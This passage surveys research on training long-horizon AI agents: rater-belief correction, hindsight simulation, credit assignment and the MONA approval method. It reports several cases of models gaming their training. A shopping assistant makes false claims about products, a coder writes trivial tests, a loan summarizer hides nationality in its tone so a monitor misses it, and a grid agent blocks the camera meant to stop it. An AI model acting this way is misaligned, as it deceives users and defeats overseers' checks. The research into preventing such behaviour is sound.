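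The paper's example of overjustification is a doctoral student who meets with an advisor for one hour a week. The student could summarize the past week in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan. Spending the full hour on the summary gives the advisor a better picture of the work but leaves no time to plan the next steps. An agent on a long project could similarly spend too much of its time demonstrating progress.

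The theory was designed for events that raters can't see as they happen, but it also applies to later consequences if we treat everything after the clip as an unseen part of the trajectory. Deceptive inflation then includes any policy that looks good because raters expect a better future than the one it leads to.

A training program could correct for some of this if it were given an exact model of what raters believe. In four small test cases, standard training never found the best policy, while a version given the rater's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those to luck. The correction can fail because some differences never affect the ratings. If a successful installation looks the same with and without hidden errors, the ratings determine only an average value for the two, and no amount of data will separate them.

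Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop the idea of correcting for raters' beliefs. They return to the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. If the training program knows that the rater believed the hand had grasped it, it can give the good rating to real grasping instead of to what the robot did. They suggest using large AI models to represent what raters believe, but their work is theoretical. If this correction were applied to late consequences, a good rating for the sales decision would count in favor of "sales rise and customers stay." The rater would no longer have to be right about the customers, but the agent would have to predict correctly whether they stay.

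*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to language-model agents that people judge mainly by final results, and adds a monitor that checks the full record for deception.

### Showing raters a simulated outcome

Another approach removes the need for raters to forecast. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates what happens after an interaction and shows the rater the result before asking for a rating.

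Their main test involves a shopping assistant. A customer needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution and can choose among three models or buy nothing. The assistant can see the features of each model, but the customer has to ask. Buying nothing has a true utility of 0, and buying a television without the required feature has a utility of −1. Buying a suitable one has a utility equal to the lowest price of any suitable model divided by the price the customer paid, so the cheapest suitable model has a utility of 1.

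Liang and colleagues first trained assistants on ratings given right after the conversation. An AI model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customer and the rater. As training went on, satisfaction rose while true utility fell. The table shows the final results for the Llama-2-7B assistant under two common training methods, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training method | When the rater judged | Satisfaction | True utility |
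|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Right after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The assistant trained on immediate ratings learned to make false claims. In one conversation, it told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. The assistant trained on simulated outcomes correctly said that none met the requirement. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with assistants that recommended restaurants and online courses.

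The reason for the difference is whose beliefs determine the rating. Let s be the real situation when the conversation ends, including the features of each television, and let z be the customer's state of mind. EU(s, z) is the utility to expect if the customer acts on z in situation s, with later rewards discounted as usual. The two ways of rating then estimate

foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

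hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here b is the customer's belief about the situation, P is the simulator's belief about it, and w is the information the simulator has. The assistant's words can change z and, through it, b, but they can't change P as long as the simulator doesn't use the conversation to work out the facts.

Suppose no television has 8K resolution, but the assistant claims that the cheapest one does and the customer is 95 percent convinced. The customer expects a utility of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9 from buying it. An honest answer leads to no purchase and a utility of 0, so a rating based on foresight favors the lie. The purchase is actually worth −1, so a rating based on hindsight favors the honest answer.

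Liang and colleagues tested the assistants with 200 participants in ten shopping scenarios. Half the participants used an assistant trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. They all rated the service after deciding and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Those who had bought something could then keep or return it.

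| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who returned the item | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the assistants, with the worse one rated slightly higher. The ratings diverged only after people knew what they had bought.

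The study was much simpler than real shopping. Participants chose from a short list of questions, read prepared answers and learned the outcome within minutes rather than after living with a television for a year. All the ratings used in training came from the AI judge, although its preferences matched those of a majority of people in each of ten scenarios the researchers checked.

### When errors in the simulation matter

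Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's prediction errors do not encourage deception, because the errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the customer. To test this, they replaced the large simulator with the much weaker model behind the assistant itself. Under PPO, true utility was 0.12, a little below the 0.18 with the large simulator but far above the −0.71 with immediate ratings.

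Their argument does rule out getting a good rating by making the rater expect a good outcome. But the assistant's words still affect what the customer buys. Suppose the simulator wrongly treats a brand of television as reliable. If the assistant tells the truth about the brand, the customer buys nothing, for a utility of 0. If it says the brand is reliable, the customer buys one, and the simulated outcome is worth 1, although the real television soon breaks and the purchase is worth −1. The rater sees the simulated outcome and prefers the assistant that lied.

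An error in the simulator can therefore reward deception whenever a lie leads the customer to a choice that the simulator overrates. Training would tend to find such errors, just as it finds situations that a reward model overrates. The shopping experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem, because the outcome depended mainly on whether an item had a listed feature.

An accurate account of the outcome can also leave out something important. In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. An assistant trained with simulated outcomes claimed that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. During training, the rater had learned about the item the customer bought but not the alternatives, so a purchase like this would have looked fine. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that showed the rater full information about all the options,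 which aligned satisfaction with true utility.

For an agent that works over months, the simulation has to cover much more time. Liang and colleagues prove that if raters see N steps of the outcome, the estimated difference in utility between two policies can be wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With one step per day and an effective horizon of one year, a simulation of 30 days leaves 92 percent of the largest possible error. Reducing that to 10 percent takes about 840 days, as it did for real clips. A simulator can produce 840 days of events without anyone having to wait, but the formula assumes that those events are right.

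Mistakes also build on one another. Suppose a simulator has a 95 percent chance of getting the important events of a month right if it got the previous month right. It then has a 54 percent chance of getting a whole year right and a 29 percent chance for two years. Some mistakes would not affect the rating, but the simulator still has to predict which decisions will work, and the models on Taste-Bench often failed at this even when a quick test would have settled the question. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for long processes with many stages.

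Keeping the agent's words out of the simulator also becomes harder. In the shop, the simulator needs only what the customer wants and what each item offers. To simulate a year of running a company, it would need the agent's plans, budgets and reports. If an overly optimistic budget makes the simulated year go better, training will reward such budgets, and the agent will again benefit from creating false expectations. Bank records and signed contracts would be a safer starting point, but after several months in charge, the agent will have influenced many of those too.

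## Tracing a late outcome back to the actions behind it

Even after a rater has seen the real outcome, or an accurate simulation of it, someone or something still has to work out which of the agent's actions, if any, caused it. If customers leave in December, the cause may be a price rise in March, a careless reply in June or nothing the agent did.

Training from clips raises this problem in two places. The reward model has to divide a single judgment of a whole clip among its steps. The agent then receives a reward for each step and has to link late rewards to the early actions that led to them.

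### One verdict for ten steps

Suppose that in a ten-step clip, an agent handling a complaint offers a refund in step 4 and asks the customer for a review in step 9. Raters prefer this clip to ten steps of paperwork 88 percent of the time. If the paperwork clip has a total reward of 0, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the complaint clip a total of 2. The table shows three ways to reach that total.

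| Refund | Review request | Each of the other eight steps | Total | Predicted chance that a refund plus nine steps of paperwork beats paperwork alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 55% |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| 5 | −3 | 0 | 2 | 99% |

All three divisions fit the verdict on the complaint clip equally well, but training on the first would produce an agent that prolongs conversations, on the second an agent that gives refunds, and on the third an agent that gives refunds and avoids asking for reviews. The last column shows how another comparison can distinguish between them. If raters see a refund in the middle of paperwork, a few dozen answers are enough to tell 55 percent from 88 percent. But if the agent always apologizes just before it offers a refund, no comparison of its clips can show whether the raters liked the apology or the refund.

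*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) points out that when comparisons are scarce, the choice among reward functions that fit them is arbitrary. The reward model may get the total for each rated clip right but assign the wrong rewards to the steps within it, and it then fails on behavior it hasn't seen.

Hindsight PRIOR estimates which steps in a clip mattered. It trains a second network, a world model, to predict what happens next in the environment. This network uses attention, a set of weights that determine how much each earlier step contributes to a prediction. The method multiplies the clip's predicted return by each step's weight to get a target reward for that step. If the predicted return is 2 and one step, such as a refund, has half the attention, that step's target is 1. Training then fits the reward model to both the raters' choices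 and these targets.

On simulated robot-arm tasks, the method's average success rate, normalized against an agent trained on the true reward, was 0.66, compared with 0.56 for the best of four earlier methods. On walking and similar movement tasks, it averaged 0.59, compared with 0.55. Dividing the return evenly worked about as well as having no targets, so the attention weights seem to carry useful information. But they can't replace the raters. When Verma and Metcalf weighted the targets so heavily that the raters' choices hardly mattered, the agent learned nothing.

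The method assumes the steps that help a network predict the future are also the ones people care about, but a program, not people, made all the choices in these tests. Attention weights are never negative, so every step in a clip with a positive total gets a positive target, even if it was a mistake, and only the raters' other choices can correct this.

### Updating from the whole clip

Another option is to leave the verdict undivided. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual method misuses its model. That method trains the model on totals for whole clips, then uses it to evaluate single steps, where the comparisons have barely constrained its outputs.

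Their method learns an advantage for each step but uses only the sum over the clip, A. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, and every action in a clip gets the same weight:

weight = exp(A / λ)

The number λ controls how strongly training favors the best clips. With λ = 1, the actions in a clip with A = 2 count about 7.4 times as much as those in a clip with A = 0. *SP3O* similarly avoids the division by applying one estimated difference between two clips to the probabilities of all the actions in them.

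Taranovic and colleagues compared whole-clip and single-step updates on ten robot-arm tasks, using clips of 64 steps. With 500 comparisons, agents succeeded 78 percent of the time with whole-clip updates and 63 to 67 percent with single-step updates, depending on the type of network. With 50 comparisons, they succeeded 51 to 52 percent of the time with whole-clip updates and 40 to 44 percent with single-step updates. Single-step updates performed worse as clips got longer, with most of the decline occurring by about 16 steps, because the judgment of a longer clip has to be divided among more steps.

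A program using an expert policy produced most of the labels, but ten people also compared 50 pairs of clips for each of two tasks. When trained on the people's answers, agents using the better version of the new method opened a door 86 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the best earlier method. On a button-pressing task, the two methods' results were too close to tell which was better.

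The recordings came from four policies of different skill, so a clip was usually good or bad throughout, which suited the method. But if a clip contains 63 sensible actions and one disastrous one, the agent learns to imitate all 64 or none.

### Carrying a late loss back

Even if the reward model scores every step correctly, the agent still has to work out which of its earlier actions led to a late outcome. Suppose an agent cuts customer support. Replies slow down, complaints pile up, customers start comparing offers, and when renewals come due, they leave, for a loss of 10 points. The agent has to connect that loss to the cut.

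The standard way to do this is temporal-difference learning. After each step, the agent nudges its estimate of a state's value toward the reward it just received plus its estimate for the next state. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives the rule as

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γ V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next state and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the nudge. The table shows the estimates with α = 0.5 and no discounting. They all start at 0, and the agent goes through the same five stages in every run.

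| After run | Support cut | Slow replies | Complaints | Comparing offers | Renewals due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −7.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −1.3 | −5 | −8.8 |
| 5 | −0.3 | −1.9 | −5 | −8.1 | −9.7 |
| 9 | −5 | −7.5 | −9.1 | −9.8 | −10 |
| 14 | −9.1 | −9.7 | −9.9 | −10 | −10 |

After the first run, only the last estimate has changed. The loss moves back one stage per run, so it doesn't reach the estimate for cutting support until the fifth run. That estimate takes nine runs to reach half its correct value. In general, a chain of k stages takes 2k − 1 runs, so a year of daily steps would take 729 runs, each lasting a year.

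Discounting also reduces how much a late outcome counts toward the value of early actions. With γ = 0.99 per day, a loss of 10 points at the end of a 365-step chain is worth only −0.26 at the beginning. A small immediate gain would outweigh it, even after the agent had learned the correct value.

Learning can be slower than in this example. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates needed to correct a wrong estimate can grow exponentially with the delay. In the table, the agent always gives the newest run half the weight. If it weighted all runs equally, each extra stage would roughly triple the number of runs it needed.

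A program can speed this up by replaying stored runs, or by passing rewards back more than one step at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a range of methods, from temporal-difference learning, which goes back one step, to Monte Carlo methods, which go back through the whole episode. With a Monte Carlo method, the agent would link the loss to the support cut after one run, but it would also link the effects of everything else that happened that year to the cut. Suppose cutting support lowers the year's result by 5 points, and other causes make that result vary with a standard deviation of about 50 points. The agent would need about 800 years with the cut and 800 without it before the difference in average results was twice its standard error.

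### Rewarding changes in the forecast

Arjona-Medina and colleagues proposed moving the reward instead. Their method, RUDDER, trains a network on completed runs to predict the final return at every step. The agent's reward for a step is the change in that prediction. In the support example, the prediction might go from 0 to −6 when the agent makes the cut, to −7 when complaints pile up and to −10 when the customers leave. The agent then gets −6 for the cut, −1 when complaints pile up and −3 when the customers leave.

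These rewards still add up to −10. If the last forecast differs from the real return, the agent receives the difference at the end, so the total for every run stays the same. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policies also stay the same, even if the forecasts are poor. With perfect forecasts, the expected future reward is always zero, so the agent can choose well by averaging the immediate reward for each action, without looking further ahead. The network does the same job as a rater who judges by regret and foresees the loss, but it learns to forecast from finished runs.

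One test of RUDDER uses a grid with a time bomb. If the agent reaches the bomb, it has a 50 percent chance of earning 1,000 points at the end. Every step toward the bomb loses a few points and every step away gains a few, so running away looks better at first. At every delay tested, RUDDER was faster than temporal-difference and Monte Carlo methods at learning to go to the bomb, and its lead grew with the delay. In a version of the Atari game Bowling that gave the score only at the end, RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball into the pins.

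The results were less clear across 52 Atari games. RUDDER learned faster than the standard method on 32 and slower on 20, and it had the higher final score on 29. The researchers say its network has trouble with very long sequences, and for Atari they limited it to stretches of 500 frames. They also say that moving rewards around can create false ones.

Later researchers simplified how the total reward is divided among steps. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) lists methods that fit step rewards directly to the total, spread the total evenly, or fit it using a random subset of the steps. For language-model agents, Zhang finds similar ideas in newer methods that spread a final reward over words or turns, train a network to predict an agent's progress, or ask a language model to review the run.

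These methods mostly try to improve on GRPO, a common way to train language models. GRPO has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's result with the group's average. Every action in an attempt gets the same credit, so one bad early tool call can lower the score of dozens of good actions after it. *TRACE* (2026) assigns credit at each tool call instead. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has an AI judge compare successful and failed attempts to find a stretch that may have been decisive, then gives extra credit only to the actions in that stretch.

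### A judge that looks back over the run

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much it helps a judge to see what happened next. The judges are decision models, which answer a question with a choice or a probability instead of text. Most of the results concern a model called JEV, which the researchers used in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online store.

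JEV performed poorly as an agent, completing 42.9 percent of the household tasks when it chose the actions itself. It completed 70.8 percent of the tasks that involved moving two objects in either order, but only 14.7 percent of those with a required order, such as heating a mug before putting it away. When it held a cold mug at the destination, it tended to put the mug down instead of heating it. Across 116 situations of this kind, JEV gave the step toward heating, cleaning or cooling the object a probability of 14.6 percent, which rose to 77.6 percent when the placement was removed from the goal. So JEV could usually identify the required step, but it favored the easier step of placing the object when the goal included both.

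They then had JEV score the actions in recorded runs. Its input was either the part of the run up to an action or the whole run, without a label for whether the task had succeeded. The question was either whether the task would succeed or whether the action had contributed usefully. The table shows its scores on the contribution question for a run in which the agent put a cold mug in a cabinet, then took it out again and heated it.

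| Action | Run up to the action | Plus the immediate result | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks around a second time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Puts the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Takes the mug out again | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Goes to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Opens the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Heats the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Puts the hot mug in the cabinet | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

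At first, JEV made the same mistake as a judge that it had made as an agent. It favored putting the cold mug away and gave little credit to going to the microwave. Adding one more observation made this worse, because the mug was now in the cabinet, as the task seemed to require. JEV's score for opening the microwave rose only once the observations showed the agent heating the mug. Including the whole run reduced the error, but JEV still scored putting the mug away cold higher than going to the microwave.

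The question put to the judge mattered as much as how much of the run it was shown. In 462 recorded runs, Liu and colleagues compared actions that achieved a subgoal with actions that changed nothing. Given the whole run and the contribution question, JEV scored the useful actions 0.36 higher on average. With the success question, the gap was only 0.05. A judge that is shown how a run ends will give nearly the same answer about success for every action in it, mostly repeating the outcome.

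Finally, the researchers used these scores to train a small language model with GRPO. They subtracted the group's average score from each action's score and added half the difference to the credit from the outcome.

| What JEV saw and was asked | Household tasks completed | Purchases completed |
|---|---|---|
| JEV not used, outcome reward alone | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Run up to the action: will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 67.7% |
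| Run up to the action: did it help? | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Whole run: will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Whole run: did it help? | 82.9% | 71.4% |

Asking the contribution question while showing the judge the whole run gave the best results in both environments. The advantage was largest on tasks with a required order, where the trained model completed 86.8 percent of them, far more than JEV could complete itself. A judge that looks back doesn't have to forecast, and forecasting is where the judges on Taste-Bench did worst.

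The comparison among the four versions with JEV is more reliable than the comparison with outcome reward alone, because the figures for outcome reward alone come from an earlier paper. The researchers tested each trained model three times but do not report repeated training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, used the same judge in a similar way and found a larger gain. They gave JEV the log of each run, including whether the run had succeeded, and asked it whether each step had made progress. The share of household tasks completed rose from 66.3 to 90.0 percent.

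The scores helped most when the outcomes were uninformative. At the start of training, all eight attempts failed on 9 of 16 household tasks, so the outcomes didn't show what to do differently. JEV still scored individual steps differently. In one set of failed attempts, it gave high scores to opening the fridge and taking a potato, and near-zero scores to actions that did nothing.

The agent did worse when Fan and colleagues replaced JEV with a simpler rule that gave 1 point to any valid action that had an effect and did not repeat an earlier one. The agent learned to satisfy the rule by looking around, checking what it was carrying and examining objects. Partway through training, it completed 11 percent of the tasks, compared with 37 percent with outcome reward alone and 72 percent with JEV.

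Good scores can also teach an agent the wrong behavior if the training program compares the wrong actions. In the online store, an untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so JEV gave purchases low scores and searches high ones. When the program compared every step with the average of all steps, the agent learned to browse more and buy less. Comparing purchases only with other purchases fixed this.

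The program credits each action only for its own step score. If the judge misses a delayed harm, later scores therefore can't correct the agent, as with ratings based on regret, and the outcome reward is the only signal that can.

### What one record can't settle

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the household tasks lasted at most 30 actions, and a program could check the result. The records also contained nearly everything that affected the result. For example, if the mug was hot, the agent had heated it. When a company loses customers, however, the agent's decisions are only one possible cause. A competitor may have cut prices, a salesperson may have ignored instructions, or a recession may have begun.

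Zhang notes that seeing an outcome does not show how much of it was due to luck and how much to the agent's actions. Suppose an agent keeps stock low, which is sensible given what it knows, and then an unexpected port strike empties the shelves. A judge that sees the strike may mark the decision down, which would teach the agent to keep too much stock.

A record may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with an example that we can translate into prices. Suppose an agent cuts prices whenever demand is weak and leaves them alone when demand is strong. The record shows the price cuts but not the demand, and the company meets its sales target every month. Half the months have weak demand. Two explanations fit equally well:

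| | Weak month without a price cut | Strong month with a price cut | Average effect of price cuts on the chance of meeting the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | Misses the target | Meets the target | +50 percentage points |
| Explanation 2 | Meets the target | Misses the target, because stock runs out | −50 percentage points |

The two explanations differ only about how the months would have gone if things had been different. So a longer record of the same behavior would not help decide between them, and neither would a more capable judge with no other information.

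If researchers can restore the situation before an action, they can measure the action's effect on a late outcome. They run both options many times, keep everything else the same, and take the average difference in outcome. GRPO's repeated attempts and Taste-Bench's paired runs rely on a looser version of this comparison. RLHS replaces the missing run with a simulation, so the credit it assigns to an action depends on whether the simulator is accurate.

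An agent that manages one company for a year gets only one attempt at that year. It could make the opposite choice the following year, but by then its competitors would have changed their prices and its customers would remember what it did the first time.

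## Approving plans before they are carried out

A rater could read the agent's plan, or its next proposed step, and reward it according to how well the rater expects it to turn out. Because the reward comes before the consequences, nobody has to trace a loss in December back to a decision in March. The method depends on raters' ability to recognize a good plan.

### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from clips, had proposed such agents in 2014 and called them approval-directed. *Abstract approval-direction* gives the rule that an agent should pick the action its human operator would, on reflection, consider best. An approval-directed chess program makes the moves it predicts its operator will rate highly, rather than the moves it predicts will win.

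The agent therefore acts only on ideas that look good both to itself and to the operator. Christiano accepted this limit because he expected mistakes to do less damage. An agent with a slightly wrong goal may pursue it with all its ability and has a reason to hide the problem. But if an operator rates actions carelessly, an approval-directed agent would probably just act carelessly too.

The ratings still have to reflect how much is at stake. In Christiano's example, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and believes the operator knows whether it will. If the operator always gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives. If a collapse would instead get a rating of −1,000, the expected rating falls to about −9 and the agent takes another route. The agent would not learn how bad a collapse is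 if the operator only picked the better of two plans.

### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned approval into a training method for reinforcement learning called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). It addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. It is meant especially for hacks that take several steps, such as weakening a safety check today to exploit it tomorrow.

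Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action aₜ in state sₜ that maximizes

r(sₜ, aₜ) + expected value of [γ r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ² r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …]

MONA looks for the action that maximizes

rᴵ(sₜ, aₜ) + rᴬ(sₜ, aₜ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a rater, a group of people or an AI judge. The formula leaves out later rewards, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0. To train a neural network this way, the program cuts each recorded attempt into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and treats each step as a complete task.

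In ordinary reinforcement learning, tomorrow's profit raises the value of weakening the safety check today. MONA counts that profit only toward tomorrow's action, and rewards weakening the check according to how good the overseer thinks it is now. The overseer can therefore discourage the scheme without detecting it, as long as weakening the check doesn't look like a good idea. The agent can still act with the future in mind, but its foresight comes from the overseer, just as it comes from the raters when the agent learns advantages from raters who judge by regret.

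Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. So it still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step. They also acknowledge that an agent might complete the first half of a scheme by accident, or for some other reward, and then learn to exploit it.

### The test environments

The first environment is a two-step programming task. The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash reads a problem and writes ten test cases for it, then writes a program. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are valid and correct, but not on whether they cover the whole problem. The reward for the program depends on how many of these tests it passes.

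After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had found the loophole. When asked to sort a list, it wrote a program that returned its input unchanged, and it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. This model earned less measured reward but did better on independent tests that neither model had seen. The pattern held over ten runs of each method. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model at the start that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions.

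In the second environment, the same model handles loan applications. It first summarizes an application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the applicant based only on the summary. The researchers invented the data so that the correct answer always matches nationality but matches the applicant's finances only 70 percent of the time. A correct answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer scores −1, so the best possible average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

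MONA reached about 0.4, while ordinary reinforcement learning went higher. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. It wrote favorably about the finances of a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, but for an English applicant with identical figures, it wrote a warning that very little money was left over. An AI monitor that checked the summaries for references to nationality rarely flagged any. When the researchers switched the nationalities on the applications, this model's performance dropped sharply, while MONA's stayed the same.

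The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4-by-4 grid in which an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box falling in, so the agent is meant to deliver only one. The agent can earn more by pushing a box in front of the camera and then delivering both boxes. It delivered one box when trained with one-step optimization and perfect approval, but learned to block the camera when trained with a longer horizon.

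Farquhar and colleagues also tried horizons in between, where the agent maximizes its real rewards over the next few steps plus the overseer's approval of the step after that. *SP3O* similarly scores a clip by its rewards plus a forecast. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without hacking, but the researchers could only recognize it because they knew what the hack was.

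In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the data that the original team released for a neural-network version of this task. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5 percent of attempts and did what the designers intended in 7.7 percent. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 percent.

The approval in those runs came from an exact calculation of how useful each step was. Heath replaced that calculation with learned classifiers that estimated whether a step belonged to intended behavior or to a hack. The best agent trained with these classifiers never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9 percent of attempts. Heath's training runs had at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. The result doesn't show whether learned approval would remain safe with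 more training, because an agent that can barely push a box has little opportunity to cheat.

### Approval that depends on results

An obvious way to improve approval is to see what an action leads to before rating it. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan task. A fixed copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent soon went back to hiding the nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the fixed model responded to that tone.

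They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its actual consequences. This conflicts with the method of Liang and colleagues, who made a shopping assistant more honest by showing raters a simulated outcome. If the simulation includes the agent's later actions, raters can also end up rewarding the agent for setting up a scheme that ends in a good-looking result.

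The same problem can arise when an overseer relies on better forecasters. Suppose a bank asks a prediction market how well each loan summary will support correct decisions. Traders who notice the nationality hidden in a summary will predict a high score, and the bank will approve the summary without knowing why they scored it highly. Farquhar and colleagues consider it safest for overseers to estimate a step's value themselves, using only reasons they understand.

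### What approval gains and loses

A MONA agent can still become better than its overseer at the task. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the value an expert could achieve from the next state, the agent does at least as well as the expert in every state. It picks the action that would leave the expert in the best position, even if the expert would never have thought of it. Similarly, a chess player of modest skill can recognize a strong position without being able to find the moves that lead to it. If the approval reflects perfect foresight, the agent behaves optimally.

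But the agent can't learn to prefer a strategy if the overseer doesn't see its merit. In a 2016 game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players, who understood its strength only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues expect such a move to be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA.

Which effect matters more depends on whether the overseer's forecast or the measured result is closer to the truth. The table gives invented scores for two decisions at a company.

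| Choice | Measured result | True worth | Overseer's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey all customers | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Survey only customers who just received a refund | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Keep the repair manuals private | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Publish the repair manuals | 8 | 8 | 3 |

In the first decision, the agent designs the survey that will measure its own work. If it surveys only customers who have just received a refund, it can neglect everyone else without lowering its score. The overseer doesn't suspect this neglect, but expects a narrow survey to be less informative. An agent trained on results learns to use the narrow survey, which leads to a true worth of 4, while an agent trained on approval surveys everyone, which leads to a true worth of 6.

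In the second decision, publishing the manuals reduces the company's repair income at first, but independent repair shops then start to recommend its products. The accounts measure both effects correctly, while the overseer foresees only the lost income. Training on results leads to an outcome worth 8 and training on approval to one worth 5, although an agent trained on results might need many years of experience to discover the benefit.

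As with ratings based on regret, a loss that the overseer doesn't foresee never counts against the decision that caused it. MONA prevents an agent from planning harm that the overseer doesn't understand, but it doesn't prevent harm that neither of them expects.

Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect most hacks and correct the reward. They developed it for agents whose strategies people can no longer understand.

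### Research plans before and after execution

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well ratings of plans match later results. They started with written proposals for research on language models, which expert reviewers had already rated. Some of the ideas came from human experts and others from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to 43 other experts, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying them out and wrote short papers about the results. New reviewers rated the papers without knowing whether an idea came from a person or the AI. The table shows average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

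| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's proposals scored significantly higher than the human ideas before anyone had tried them, but their scores fell much further afterward. The human ideas then scored higher on every measure, though with so few projects this lead could be due to chance.

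Within each group, ratings of the proposals also did little to predict which ideas would do well. The correlation between overall scores before and after the ideas were carried out was −0.09 for the AI's 24 ideas and 0.16 for the 19 human ones. With so few ideas, the study could have missed a moderate correlation, but the results show no sign of a strong one.

The reviewers' comments help explain this. Many who rated proposals assumed that the method would work. They seldom examined the design of the experiments, and almost entirely overlooked missing comparisons and high computing costs, which reviewers noticed once they could read about real experiments. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that didn't exist, according to the person who carried out the proposal.

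The experts who carried out the approved plans also made about three changes per project, to details such as the datasets, the language models tested and the prompts. In six of the AI's projects, they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money. One of these planned evaluations, a study with native speakers of several languages, had been a major reason for the reviewers' excitement, and its absence later counted against the paper. Leaving out all six projects did not change the study's conclusions.

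An agent rewarded for its written plan has no reason to make the plan feasible or to follow it. The overseer would need to approve each step as the agent takes it, checking it against the original plan. But if the steps are too small, the overseer may not see where they lead, and if they are too large, one step can contain a whole scheme. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that people can still evaluate accurately. For an agent that runs a company, this could be a single contract rather than a plan for the year.

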